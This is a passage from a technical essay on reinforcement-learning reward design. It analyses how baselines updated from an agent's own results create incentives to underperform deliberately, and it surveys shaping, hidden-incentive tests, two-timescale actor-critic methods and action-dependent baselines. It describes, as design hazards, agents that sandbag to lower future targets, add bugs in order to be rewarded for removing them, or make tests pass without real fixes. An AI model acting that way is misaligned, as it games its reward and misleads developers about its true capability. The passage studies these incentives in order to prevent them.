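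The Russian factories are a closer parallel for an agent without foresight, because they could collect the reward as soon as they had produced and destroyed the extra waste. Suppose a designer rewards a coding agent for each bug it removes, including bugs it has just added. The agent can then earn reward by adding bugs and removing them. It can do this without valuing reward in later episodes, and updating the baseline more slowly would not prevent it, because the agent raises its baseline and collects the reward within the same episode.

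Replacing the agent can also break the link between current performance and later rewards. K-5 schools had less reason to hold back in grade five because another school inherited the higher target. Similarly, a model that values only its own reward loses nothing from raising its baseline if a new model takes over that baseline. If the designer instead trains one model on its total reward across both periods, the link remains.

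## Whether training teaches an agent to influence its baseline

An agent may stand to gain from a lower baseline and still never learn to lower it. The reward rule determines whether holding results down would benefit the agent, and the training method determines whether the agent gets any credit for doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if a behavior would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would learn the behavior at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A learner may fail to act on a revealed incentive because of limited data or chance, so good behavior in a test does not prove that the incentive is hidden.

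Calculations in this section without a named source are original.

### Credit that stops when the episode ends

Suppose each period of the running example is a separate training episode, and the designer uses a policy-gradient method that credits an action only with reward from the same episode. The baseline b is already fixed when the agent acts, so at every update rate, training leads to a = 1, as it would with a baseline that never changes.

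The agent's results still move its baseline. After a bad episode, the next baseline is lower and the next reward is higher, but the algorithm credits that reward to the actions of the next episode. Every action in that episode gets the same bonus, so the bonus does not favor any of them. The incentive to lower the baseline still exists, but training does not teach the agent to act on it, so the designer gets the full output instead of the 0.18 that a planning agent would produce at α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

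This protection disappears if the baseline changes during an episode. Suppose an episode has three tasks and the designer updates the baseline after each one, with α = 0.5 and no discounting. By the earlier formula, (1 − α)ⁿ, the agent keeps only 0.25 of an extra unit on the first task. All the deductions fall inside the episode, so the training method counts them.

### Predictions that cancel

A designer can subtract a prediction at every step without creating this incentive. The reward for each step has to be

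r + δ × V(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the task's own reward and V predicts the return still to come. This is the temporal-difference error, the quantity that Daswani and Leike call happiness. Every prediction after the first enters the sum twice. The formula adds it when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts it when the agent takes its next step.

An example episode has task rewards of 2, 1 and 5, so its return is 8. With δ = 1, the predictions for its three states are 6, 5 and 3, and the prediction at the end is 0 because no reward remains. In the last two rows of the table, the designer retrains the predictor after the first step. The new predictor gives 2 instead of 5 for the second state and 7 instead of 3 for the third.

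| Predictor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 2 + 5 − 6 = 1 | 1 + 3 − 5 = −1 | 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Retrained, stored prediction reused | 2 + 5 − 6 = 1 | 1 + 7 − 5 = 3 | 5 + 0 − 7 = −2 | 2 |
| Retrained, prediction recalculated | 2 + 5 − 6 = 1 | 1 + 7 − 2 = 6 | 5 + 0 − 7 = −2 | 5 |

In the first two rows, the total is the return minus the first prediction, 8 − 6 = 2, because the later predictions cancel in a telescoping sum. Retraining changes how the total is spread over the steps but not the total, provided the system calculates each prediction once and stores it for the next step. In the third row, the system added 5 as the prediction for the second state but later subtracted only 2 for the same state, so the agent gets 3 units it didn't earn. If poor work in the first step caused that prediction to fall, the agent has a reason to do poor work.

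The sum also telescopes with discounting. The return multiplies the reward at step t by δᵗ, so it adds the next state's prediction with weight δᵗ × δ = δᵗ⁺¹. One step later, it subtracts the same prediction with the same weight, and the two terms cancel.

When the reward is r − b, the system subtracts each baseline and never adds it back, so an early success that raises later baselines lowers the agent's later rewards. With the telescoping reward, the later predictions cancel, so an extra unit in the first step adds exactly one unit to the total, however much it raises those predictions.

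### The exact conditions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved more generally, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that adding δ × V(next state) − V(current state) to the task's reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any function V of the state, even one that is not an accurate prediction. They call V a potential, and the method is called potential-based shaping. They also showed that no other form of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

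Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that an agent's behavior can settle while the potential is still changing. Researchers had often assumed that the potential had to settle first. The result holds as long as the formula uses each state's potential from the time the agent visited it. The learning algorithm must also choose actions by their relative values, as most standard methods do, and the reward formula must use the same discount factor as the algorithm. If the formula uses 1 and the algorithm uses 0.9, a tenth of the second prediction is left over in the discounted total, so the agent gains by reaching states with high predictions.

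They tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The program gave a square a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it, so the potentials never settled. In another version, the random potentials tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 runs of each version, the agents still learned the shortest route, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

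When several agents learn together, shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In Devlin and Kudenko's two-agent coordination game, agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time without shaping and more often with random shaping.

Reward shaping can make an agent prefer a worse ending if final states have nonzero potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At δ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the state with the lower original reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, prevents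 this.

The first prediction remains in the total. The agent cannot change it during the episode, but retraining on the episode's results can change the first prediction of the next episode. If training credits the agent's actions with reward from later episodes, then return minus first prediction works like the reward in the running example, with each episode as one period, and the agent again has an incentive to hold results down.

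A designer who gives credit across several episodes can extend the cancellation by treating them as one long episode. The last step of each original episode then adds the discounted first prediction for the next one. But if credit stops after each episode, this extra term rewards the agent for raising its next baseline. The designer should therefore set the final prediction to zero at the point where credit stops, and not before.

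### Agents rewarded against what they have learned to expect

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated agents whose rewards do not telescope in *The pursuit of happiness*. The agents looked for food on a grid and learned with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of the discounted return from each action in each state. Some agents learned from the task's reward alone. Others learned from r − Q, the reward minus the agent's current estimate, or from the reward minus a constant, which the paper calls an aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best settings for each kind of agent in each environment.

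The table gives the average food reward that the agents collected over a lifetime on a grid of 7 by 7 squares.

| Environment | Task reward | Minus learned expectation | Minus constant | Minus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent restarts elsewhere after each find | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

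Most of the improvement came from subtracting the constant, which encouraged exploration. Visited squares without food got negative value estimates while unvisited squares stayed at zero, so the agent tried new places. The learned expectation helped mainly when the food moved. An agent that learned from the task's reward alone valued the food square at 100 and took a long time to give up on it after the food moved. With both the learned expectation and the constant subtracted, the value settled near 1, and the agent left much sooner.

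The subtraction of Q also makes an agent more short-sighted. Under r − Q, the estimate settles where

Q = r − Q + δ × (best Q in the next state)

Moving Q to one side and dividing by 2 shows that the agent acts as if its discount factor were δ/2. At δ = 0.99, a reward of 3 that arrives two steps later should be worth 2.94 now, but this agent's effective discount factor is 0.495, so it values the reward at 0.74. It would take an immediate reward of 1 instead. A smaller weight on the expectation shortens the horizon less. Dubey and colleagues found that an intermediate weight worked best when the food moved.

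Subtracting the constant also caused problems. On a larger grid, where the agent returned to the start each time it found food, the estimates for squares near the start became very negative. Some agents began to avoid the food so they would not return there, and one policy took three steps to reach food in the next square. Subtracting the learned expectation as well prevented this. In a separate task with ten nearly equal options, subtracting a constant did not improve the agents' choices and only lowered the rewards they learned from.

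The gains may also be smaller compared with better exploration methods. In a task with ten more distinct options, an algorithm designed to explore uncertain options scored 4,876, while the best agent with an adjustable aspiration level scored 4,796. None of the agents could control their own expectations, so the simulations do not show whether an agent would learn to lower them on purpose.

### What can join episodes

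An agent gets credit for lowering its baseline when something links one episode to later ones. This happens if the designer treats a long deployment as a single episode and updates the baseline during it, as in the three-task example.

Persistent memory makes it easier for an agent to use the connection between its results and its later targets. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could record that its target fell after a poor result, and so learn how to get a lower target. Keeping notes does not add any reward for poor results, but if the designer also trains the agent on its total reward across tasks, training will favor using the notes to lower the target.

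Selection among training runs can have the same effect without any memory or planning. If one run of the running example has a constant output of 1 and another has 0.2, each with its own accurate baseline, their average reward minus cost is −0.5 and −0.02 respectively. A designer who keeps the run with the higher value keeps the agent that does less, even though neither agent ever got credit for a lower baseline. Selecting on outcome minus cost avoids this, because the runs then score 0.5 and 0.18.

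An agent may work out from documentation, or from general knowledge of how developers train models, that its current results will set its later baseline. If it already values later reward, it can hold its results down even if no earlier training episode rewarded this and training limits credit to one episode.

### Tests of hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out which training methods reveal an incentive that the designer meant to hide. In the main one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

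| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it resembles deliberately doing worse now to get a lower baseline later. The designer sets the discount factor to zero, so an agent that behaves as intended defects every time.

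In the second test, a predictor has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A predictor that exploits this gives up accuracy now to make later data easier to predict. A designer who selects baseline predictors by their accuracy could favor the same behavior, which is the steering described earlier in terms of performative risk.

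Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. The learners' own discount factor was still zero, and the measure of performance had not changed.

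One cause is that the outer method evaluates learners over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a policy-gradient method, the agents again learned to cooperate if the method maximized total reward over several steps, but not if it maximized reward over only one step.

Population-based training could reveal the incentive even when it replaces learners after every step, so a longer horizon cannot explain the effect. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method picks up a correlation between cooperation and current reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which tends to raise its current reward. A persistent defector scores −0.5 per step and a persistent cooperator scores 0, so a method that compares current scores will keep the cooperator.

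The same correlation can mislead a learner without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero ended up cooperating most of the time. If previous actions were evenly mixed, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly receives −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. These failures required a contrived start, in which the agent had one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

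An agent may still learn to influence its baseline when its discount factor is zero, so a reviewer should also check how the developer tunes settings, chooses between runs and decides which version to keep. The tests are too simple to indicate how often a language-model agent would learn to do this. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the policy had a single parameter and the agents could not reason about their own training.

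### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, context swapping, which trains several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to another copy, as often as every step. A learner that cooperates then gives up 0.5 in reward, and the next learner in that copy gets the benefit.

The two runs in the selection example show how this would work for a baseline. If each baseline repeats the last outcome and the runs swap baselines every period, the run that produces 1 has a baseline of 0.2 and nets 0.3, while the run that produces 0.2 has a baseline of 1 and nets −0.82, so selection by reward now keeps the more productive run.

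In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and it prevented all the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. The number of learners should exceed the number of steps between selections, so that before the next selection no learner returns to a copy it has influenced.

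The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation, where a recommender predicted which of ten types of article a user would click on. Each recommendation increased the user's interest in that type and affected how likely similar users were to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak learners could miss the problem.

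Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies become so different that each needs different recommendations. A designer who swaps agents between baselines would have the same problem if the agents work on different kinds of tasks, because a baseline from one kind of task is a poor standard for another.

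## Choosing whether the agent or the baseline adapts faster

Training can teach an agent to keep its results low only if the agent gets credit for the resulting change in its baseline. Whether it does depends partly on how often the agent and the baseline update. If the baseline catches up with each change in the agent's behavior before the agent changes again, the agent earns most of its reward against a baseline that has already adjusted. If the baseline barely moves while the agent tries several policies, the agent compares them all against nearly the same standard. Calculations below without a cited source are original.

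### Leader and follower

The leader in a Stackelberg game moves first. If it can predict the follower's response, it chooses the action that leaves it best off after that response. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare performative prediction to such a game, in which the designer normally leads by deploying a model and the people the model affects respond.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies predictors used on people who change their data to get a better prediction. It argues that the side that updates more slowly generally leads, because the faster side has already responded by the time the slower one moves again. For example, if a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails that get past it, so the filter leads. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a trick that beats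 the current filter soon stops working. The spammers then do best with emails that will still get through after the filter has retrained on them, so the spammers lead.

Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to create a shortage, then logged back on once the pricing algorithm had raised fares. The drivers briefly gave up income to raise their later pay, much like an agent that holds its results down to lower its baseline.

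### What the two theorems guarantee

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once and the faster side then updates τ times. Their main results let τ grow without limit, so the faster side has time to reach its best response. They also assume that each side always has exactly one best response and that each order of play has exactly one equilibrium.

The first theorem covers a decision-maker that updates more slowly than the agents. The decision-maker doesn't know what the agents want, so it cannot calculate their response. Instead, it makes a small random change to its model in each epoch, measures its loss after the agents have adapted, and uses the result to decide which way to move. The theorem has these assumptions:

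- The decision-maker's loss after the agents respond is a convex function of the model, so it has no separate valleys in which the search could get stuck.
- Losses are bounded and change at a limited rate as the model or the agents' actions change.
- Over a long epoch, the agents do as well on average as the best single action against the deployed model.

The decision-maker's average loss over T epochs then approaches the lowest loss it could achieve as leader. The guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs. If the distribution map is the agents' best response, the model that achieves this lowest loss is performatively optimal. A further theorem shows that a fixed τ can be enough if the agents improve by gradient descent on an objective with enough curvature and start each epoch where they finished the last.

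The second theorem covers a decision-maker that updates faster than the agents. Its updates must converge to its best response to whatever the agents are doing. The agents must choose from a bounded range, and their updates must depend continuously on what has happened so far. Over many epochs, the agents must also do as well on average as the best single action, taking into account the decision-maker's response to each action. If losses again change at a limited rate, both sides' average losses approach their values at the equilibrium where the agents lead.

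The last condition on the agents is strong because it assumes that they learn from results that already include the response. An agent trained only on reward earned before the response doesn't satisfy it. The first theorem assumes that the agents respond only to the current model, so it doesn't cover the patient, misleading followers that Haghtalab and colleagues studied.

### A regression where both sides prefer the agents to lead

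In one of the examples from Zrnic and colleagues, a decision-maker predicts an outcome from the agents' features. The agents want high predictions and can shift their features by up to a budget B, but this doesn't change their outcomes. Take one feature with a variance of 1, a true coefficient of 1 and B = 2. The decision-maker predicts θ times the feature, and its loss is half the squared error. If the agents shift the feature by μ, the decision-maker's expected loss beyond the noise is

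(1 − θ)²/2 + (μθ)²/2

The first term is the loss from using the wrong coefficient, and the second is the loss caused by the shift. The agents' average prediction rises by μθ.

Suppose the decision-maker leads. For any positive θ, the agents gain most by using their whole budget, so μ = 2. The decision-maker then does best by choosing θ = 0.2, where its loss is 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40 and the agents' gain is 0.4.

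Suppose the agents lead. The decision-maker's best response to a shift of μ is θ = 1/(1 + μ²), so the agents gain μ/(1 + μ²). This gain is highest at μ = 1, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker rely on the feature so much less that the agents would gain less overall. At μ = 1, θ is 0.5, the decision-maker loses 0.25 and the agents gain 0.5. Both sides are better off than when the decision-maker leads. If the budget is 1 or less, the agents use all of it under either order, and the two equilibria are the same.

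This result depends on the predictor having no constant term. If the decision-maker could predict θx + c, where x is the shifted feature, it could set θ = 1 and c = −μ and predict as accurately as if no agent had shifted its feature. The agents would then gain nothing from shifting, whichever side leads.

### When the gap closes in simulations

Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression. When only agents with a negative label manipulate their features, neither side is worse off if the agents lead. They also simulate both orders of play for 50,000 epochs, using 100 artificial data points with one feature. The faster side makes 200 updates in each epoch.

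With B = 2 and a 10% or 50% chance of a positive label, both sides did clearly better when the agents led. At 90%, few agents were left to manipulate anything, and the difference disappeared. With B = 1, there was no clear difference at any of the three percentages.

In a second set of simulations, the agents had no fixed budget but lost λμ²/2 from shifting their features by μ. At λ = 1, both sides again did better when the agents led. This advantage shrank at λ = 20, which penalized shifting more heavily, and disappeared when the chance of a positive label was also 90%.

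Zrnic and colleagues compared the two orders only for linear and logistic regression, using artificial data and simulated agents with simple goals. They don't claim that letting the agents lead is better in general.

### The ranking reverses in the running example

In the running example, a slow baseline leads. The agent treats b as fixed and maximizes a − b − a²/2, so it chooses a = 1. If the baseline instead reaches the agent's average output before the agent moves again, and the agent foresees this, its payoff is

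a − a − a²/2 = −a²/2

and it chooses zero output. The table compares the two games. The first row for the running example assumes that the slow baseline has settled at the agent's average output.

| Game | Leader | Agent's action | Predictor's loss beyond noise | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Decision-maker | Shift of 2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Regression | Agents | Shift of 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
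| Running example | Baseline | Output of 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Running example | Agent | Output of 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both games the agent does less when it leads, because the predictor's response takes away part of what it would gain by doing more. The reversal comes from whether the designer wants more or less of the action being discouraged. Shifting a feature only makes predictions worse, so the decision-maker benefits when agents do less of it. The designer of a baseline wants output, which falls from 1 to 0 when the agent leads.

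The predictor's loss is the same under both orders, so a designer who chooses the update speed by prediction error alone has no reason to prefer the order that produces more work.

Many agents can raise a measured outcome either by doing the work or by gaming the measure. A coding agent, for example, might fix a program or find a way to make the tests pass without fixing it. A baseline that adapts quickly cancels the gain from both, so an agent that anticipates this has less reason to do either.

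### How slow is slow enough

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose the agent keeps the same output for n periods, then changes its policy based on its total reward over those periods. The baseline is a running average with update rate α. The gap between the agent's output and its baseline shrinks by a factor of 1 − α each period, so one more unit of output adds this much reward per period on average:

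(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / (αn)

The agent sets its output equal to this amount.

| Update rate α | Output if n = 1 | Output if n = 10 | Output if n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.634 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The output depends mainly on the product αn, which is roughly how far the baseline moves between policy changes. Even at an update rate as low as 0.01, the designer loses over a third of the output if the agent changes its policy only every 100 periods. Evaluating each policy for longer, which a developer might do to reduce noise, has the same effect as speeding up the baseline.

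The table assumes that the agent ignores reward after its next policy change. An agent that values later reward will hold back more. With α = 0.01, the earlier formula for the marginal reward gives an output of 0.50 at δ = 0.99 and only 0.09 at δ = 0.999, even if the agent can change its output every period. The baseline therefore has to adapt slowly compared with such an agent's planning horizon as well as its updates.

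An agent may also be able to choose its own speed. Zrnic and colleagues point out that because the slower side leads, two sides that both want to lead may each slow down, which could stop the interaction altogether. In the running example, the agent gets 0 if it leads and −0.5 if it follows, while the designer wants the baseline to lead, so their interests conflict. In the regression, both sides want the agents to lead.

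### Actor-critic training

Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates the return. The critic's estimates determine which actions the actor's updates make more likely. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) explains that it is common to update both at every step, with a smaller step size for the actor. The critic therefore adapts faster, which makes it the follower and the policy the leader. In the running example, an agent that leads stops working, yet actor-critic methods do learn policies that earn reward.

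Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove that training converges when the actor is slow enough. They let both step sizes shrink over time and require three things of them:

- The sum of all the steps is infinite for both sides, so neither stops before it has moved far enough.
- The sum of the squared steps is finite, so noise averages out.
- The actor's step becomes vanishingly small compared with the critic's.

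For example, the actor's step could be 1/k and the critic's 1/k^0.6 at update k. The critic's step would be about 6 times the actor's after 100 updates, 40 times after 10,000 and 250 times after a million. A critic's step that was always ten times the actor's would not satisfy the last requirement.

The policy eventually changes so slowly that it is almost fixed while the critic learns its value. On the actor's slower timescale, the critic has nearly always finished learning. The two-timescale proof uses this separation to analyze the actor and the critic almost independently.

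The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions and to a critic that is a weighted sum of chosen features. The features have to suit the policy, because a critic that leaves out information the gradient depends on can bias it. The slope of the average cost with respect to the policy's parameters then repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. If the critic gives older observations less weight, the slope comes within any chosen distance of zero, provided the reduction in weight is small enough. A slope of zero doesn't guarantee the best policy, because the slope is also zero at a policy that larger changes could improve but small ones can't.

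### Why the policy's lead does no harm

*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) also describes ordinary actor-critic training as a Stackelberg game that the actor leads. It notes that, as leader, the actor can take the critic's reaction into account. The ordinary policy gradient doesn't, because it treats the critic's current estimate as a constant.

The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the baseline b always catches up with the agent's output a. The slope of the agent's payoff, a − b − a²/2, can be calculated in two ways:

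- With b treated as a constant, the slope is 1 − a, so training leads to a = 1.
- With the response of b included, the slope is 1 − 1 − a = −a, so training leads to a = 0.

The speeds are the same in both calculations. Leading harms the designer only if the agent's updates include the effect of its output on the baseline. Konda and Tsitsiklis's algorithm subtracts from each new cost a running average of past costs, which updates at the critic's faster speed. This does no harm because the actor's updates ignore its effect on the average.

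A designer can't rely on this protection for every training method. Some methods try a policy, let the baseline settle, and compare total rewards, so the comparison includes the baseline's response even though nobody wrote it into a formula. The random search that Zrnic and colleagues use for the slower side works this way, as does Chen and Huang's method. If the reward is the outcome minus the baseline, both would move the agent toward zero output.

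### Including the critic's response on purpose

Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, deliberately include the response. Their leader follows the total derivative of its objective, which has two parts:

total derivative = ordinary gradient + (change in the follower's best response) × (effect of that response on the leader's objective)

If the actor leads, the second part estimates how the critic will change after the policy changes. Output doesn't collapse as it does in the running example, because the actor is trained to raise the critic's prediction of the return, and its objective doesn't subtract that prediction from the outcome. If the critic's predictions remain accurate as the policy changes, raising them means raising the true return.

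In a small example from the paper, the policy has one parameter, x, and the true reward is −x²/5. The critic predicts a reward of wx, so it is accurate when w = −x/5. At x = 0.5, an accurate critic has w = −0.1, which is also the ordinary gradient. This is only half the true slope of −0.2 because it leaves out how w will change with x. The total derivative includes that change and gives exactly −0.2. When Zheng and colleagues simulated this example, the ordinary method circled around the solution before settling, and the Stackelberg method moved to it fairly directly.

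Zheng and colleagues then compared several existing algorithms with Stackelberg versions on simulated control tasks. With the actor as leader, the Stackelberg versions did at least as well as the originals on every task. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the Stackelberg version with one critic update per actor update beat ordinary actor-critic with 80 critic updates per actor update. For deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions, the actor-led version was clearly better than the original on each task. The gains were smaller for soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for random behavior. They suggest that this bonus already reduces the circling. Versions led by the critic did worse than those led by the actor.

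The method is more complex than an ordinary gradient update because it has to invert a matrix of second derivatives, which can be numerically unstable for a neural network. Zheng and colleagues add a stabilizing term, but if that term is very large, the update turns back into the ordinary gradient. Their convergence theorem applies only when training starts close enough to a stable equilibrium. In some settings the extra computation makes no difference. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis by Hong and colleagues whose assumptions, including a critic that can represent the values exactly, make the total derivative equal to the ordinary gradient.

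A designer should check what the actor's objective contains before adding such a term. If the objective is an outcome minus a retrained baseline, the same formula gives the slope of −a, which trains the agent to produce nothing.

### Reversing the speeds

Bhatnagar and colleagues tried the opposite arrangement, which they call critic-actor, in which the actor updates faster than the critic. Ordinary actor-critic imitates policy iteration, a method that repeatedly computes the value of the current policy and then improves the policy. With the speeds reversed, the actor finds the best actions for the critic's current estimates before those estimates change much. The critic then updates its estimates as if the agent will take those actions. This imitates value iteration, another standard way to find an optimal policy.

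Critic-actor provably converges to a nearly optimal policy if the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and keeps updating every state and action. The policy's parameters are kept within a fixed limit, and a high enough limit brings the result as close to optimal as desired. Actor-critic training can therefore converge even when the critic adapts more slowly than the actor.

In experiments, both methods learned to move around grids with up to 10,000 squares, and each result is an average over five runs of 100 million steps. In three of the five experiments that stored a value for every square, critic-actor's value estimates had less than half the error of actor-critic's (17.6 versus 79.3 in the first experiment). In the other two, the errors were similar. But the more accurate values hardly improved behavior. Average rewards were about 86 to 92 and differed by less than 1 point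 between the methods in all five experiments. Computing times were also close, and Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that neither method is a clear winner.

*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extends the method to agents that maximize average reward and to critics that use features instead of a separate value for each state. It also gives an upper bound on the number of samples the critic needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the critic's mean squared error multiplies this bound by slightly more than 4, compared with about 5.7 in an earlier analysis of actor-critic by Wu and colleagues. Because both results are upper bounds, they don't prove that critic-actor always learns faster.

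Panda and Bhatnagar found that critic-actor earned the most reward of the algorithms they tested on three standard tasks, though by small margins. It needed about half as much training time as actor-critic on two of the tasks. Their algorithm also subtracts a running average of the reward at every step, and that average adapts as fast as the actor, while the critic adapts more slowly. In Konda and Tsitsiklis's algorithm, the average adapts at the critic's speed. Neither algorithm pushes the actor to lower the average, since both hold it constant when they calculate the actor's update.

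## When a learned value function biases the policy gradient

Actor-critic training avoids the collapse in the running example because the actor's update treats the baseline as a constant. Even so, an update averages over many sampled actions, and if the baseline varies with the action, that variation affects the average. Whether a learned baseline distorts training therefore depends more on its inputs than on its accuracy. Calculations below without a named source are original.

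### Why a wrong baseline does no harm on average

Let π(a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a, and r(a) the average reward for that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The expected reward is the sum of π(a) r(a) over all actions, so its slope is

sum of r(a) ∇π(a) = sum of π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

The two sides are equal because ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). The right side is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling. The algorithm multiplies each sampled reward by ∇log π(a), the direction that makes the sampled action more likely.

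Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes this average by

−b × sum of π(a) ∇log π(a) = −b × sum of ∇π(a) = −b × ∇(1) = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The proof uses this fact after moving the baseline b outside the sum. It therefore requires b to be the same for every action the agent could have chosen, but it doesn't require b to be accurate.

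Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove the same for tasks with many steps in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The baseline for an action can depend in any way on the states and actions that came before it. Once those are given, b is a fixed number, so the sum above is again zero.

Suppose a policy chooses between a good action with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, each with probability 0.5. The good action's probability is a logistic function of the policy's single parameter, so ∇log π is 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one.

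| Baseline b | Update after the good action | Update after the bad action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

For any baseline b, the average estimate is 0.25(1 − b) + 0.25b = 0.25, but a bad baseline makes the estimate noisier. To estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.05, the algorithm needs 25 samples at b = 0 and about 9,000 at b = 10. At b = 0.5, a single sample gives the exact slope.

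### A baseline that depends on the action

Now let the baseline be a prediction that differs between the two actions. The expected gradient becomes

0.25 × (1 − (prediction for good − prediction for bad))

| Prediction for the good action | Prediction for the bad action | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.05 |

The third predictor is perfect, so a designer who judged these predictors by their error would pick it, but the agent learns nothing with it. The fourth slightly overrates the good action, and training with it makes the agent choose the bad action more often.

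An action-dependent baseline can still be used if the algorithm adds back what the baseline removed from the gradient. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) gives this correction as the slope of the policy's average prediction. With predictions of 0.8 and 0, the correction is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and adding it to 0.05 gives the true gradient of 0.25. The correction requires predictions for actions the agent did not take, so a designer who has only one prediction for each completed attempt cannot calculate it.

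### What the predictor may use as input

The same problem appears in the running example if the predictor's inputs include the agent's chosen output a. Suppose the baseline rises by k for each unit of a. The agent's average reward minus cost is then a − ka − a²/2, plus a constant, which is highest at a = 1 − k. The agent produces 0.2 when k = 0.8, and nothing when the predictor is fully accurate (k = 1).

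This loss affects even an agent that ignores future rewards (a discount factor of zero), and it remains if the designer stops retraining the predictor, because the baseline responds within the same period.

The designer should therefore leave out of the baseline's inputs anything the rewarded action could have caused. For a coding agent, this excludes the finished program, its length, its running time, and any statement of confidence the agent writes. Server load is a safe input when other users cause it. But if the agent's own program overloads the server, a predictor that uses the load will lower the baseline, and the agent will get no penalty for the bad program.

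A plan is harder to classify because it comes before the work, but the agent also chose it. Suppose a good plan leads to success 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. A baseline that depends on the plan is valid for judging the steps that follow it. If the designer also uses that baseline to judge the plan itself, both plans score zero on average, and training does not teach the agent to prefer the good one.

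A programmer could create a version of this problem by accident when training a language model, where each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. The critic can produce a value before each token and another after it. The value before the token is a valid baseline, but the value after it depends on which token was chosen, so subtracting it removes the credit for that choice. In the two-action example, an accurate critic gives 0.5 before the choice and either 1 or 0 afterwards, so an off-by-one indexing error reduces the expected gradient from 0.25 to zero.

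To find such errors, a reviewer can hold the policy fixed, collect a large sample, and compare the average gradient with and without the baseline. A valid baseline changes the noise in the gradient but not its average.

### Bootstrapping from the critic

Many algorithms use the critic to estimate part of the return as well as the baseline. They take one observed reward, r, and add the critic's estimate of the rest instead of waiting for the full return. This is called bootstrapping. The weight on an action is then the temporal-difference error, r + δ × V(next state) − V(current state), where δ is the discount factor and V is the critic's estimate.

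Let e(s) be the critic's estimate for state s minus the true value. The weight on the action equals what an accurate critic would give, plus

δ × e(next state) − e(current state)

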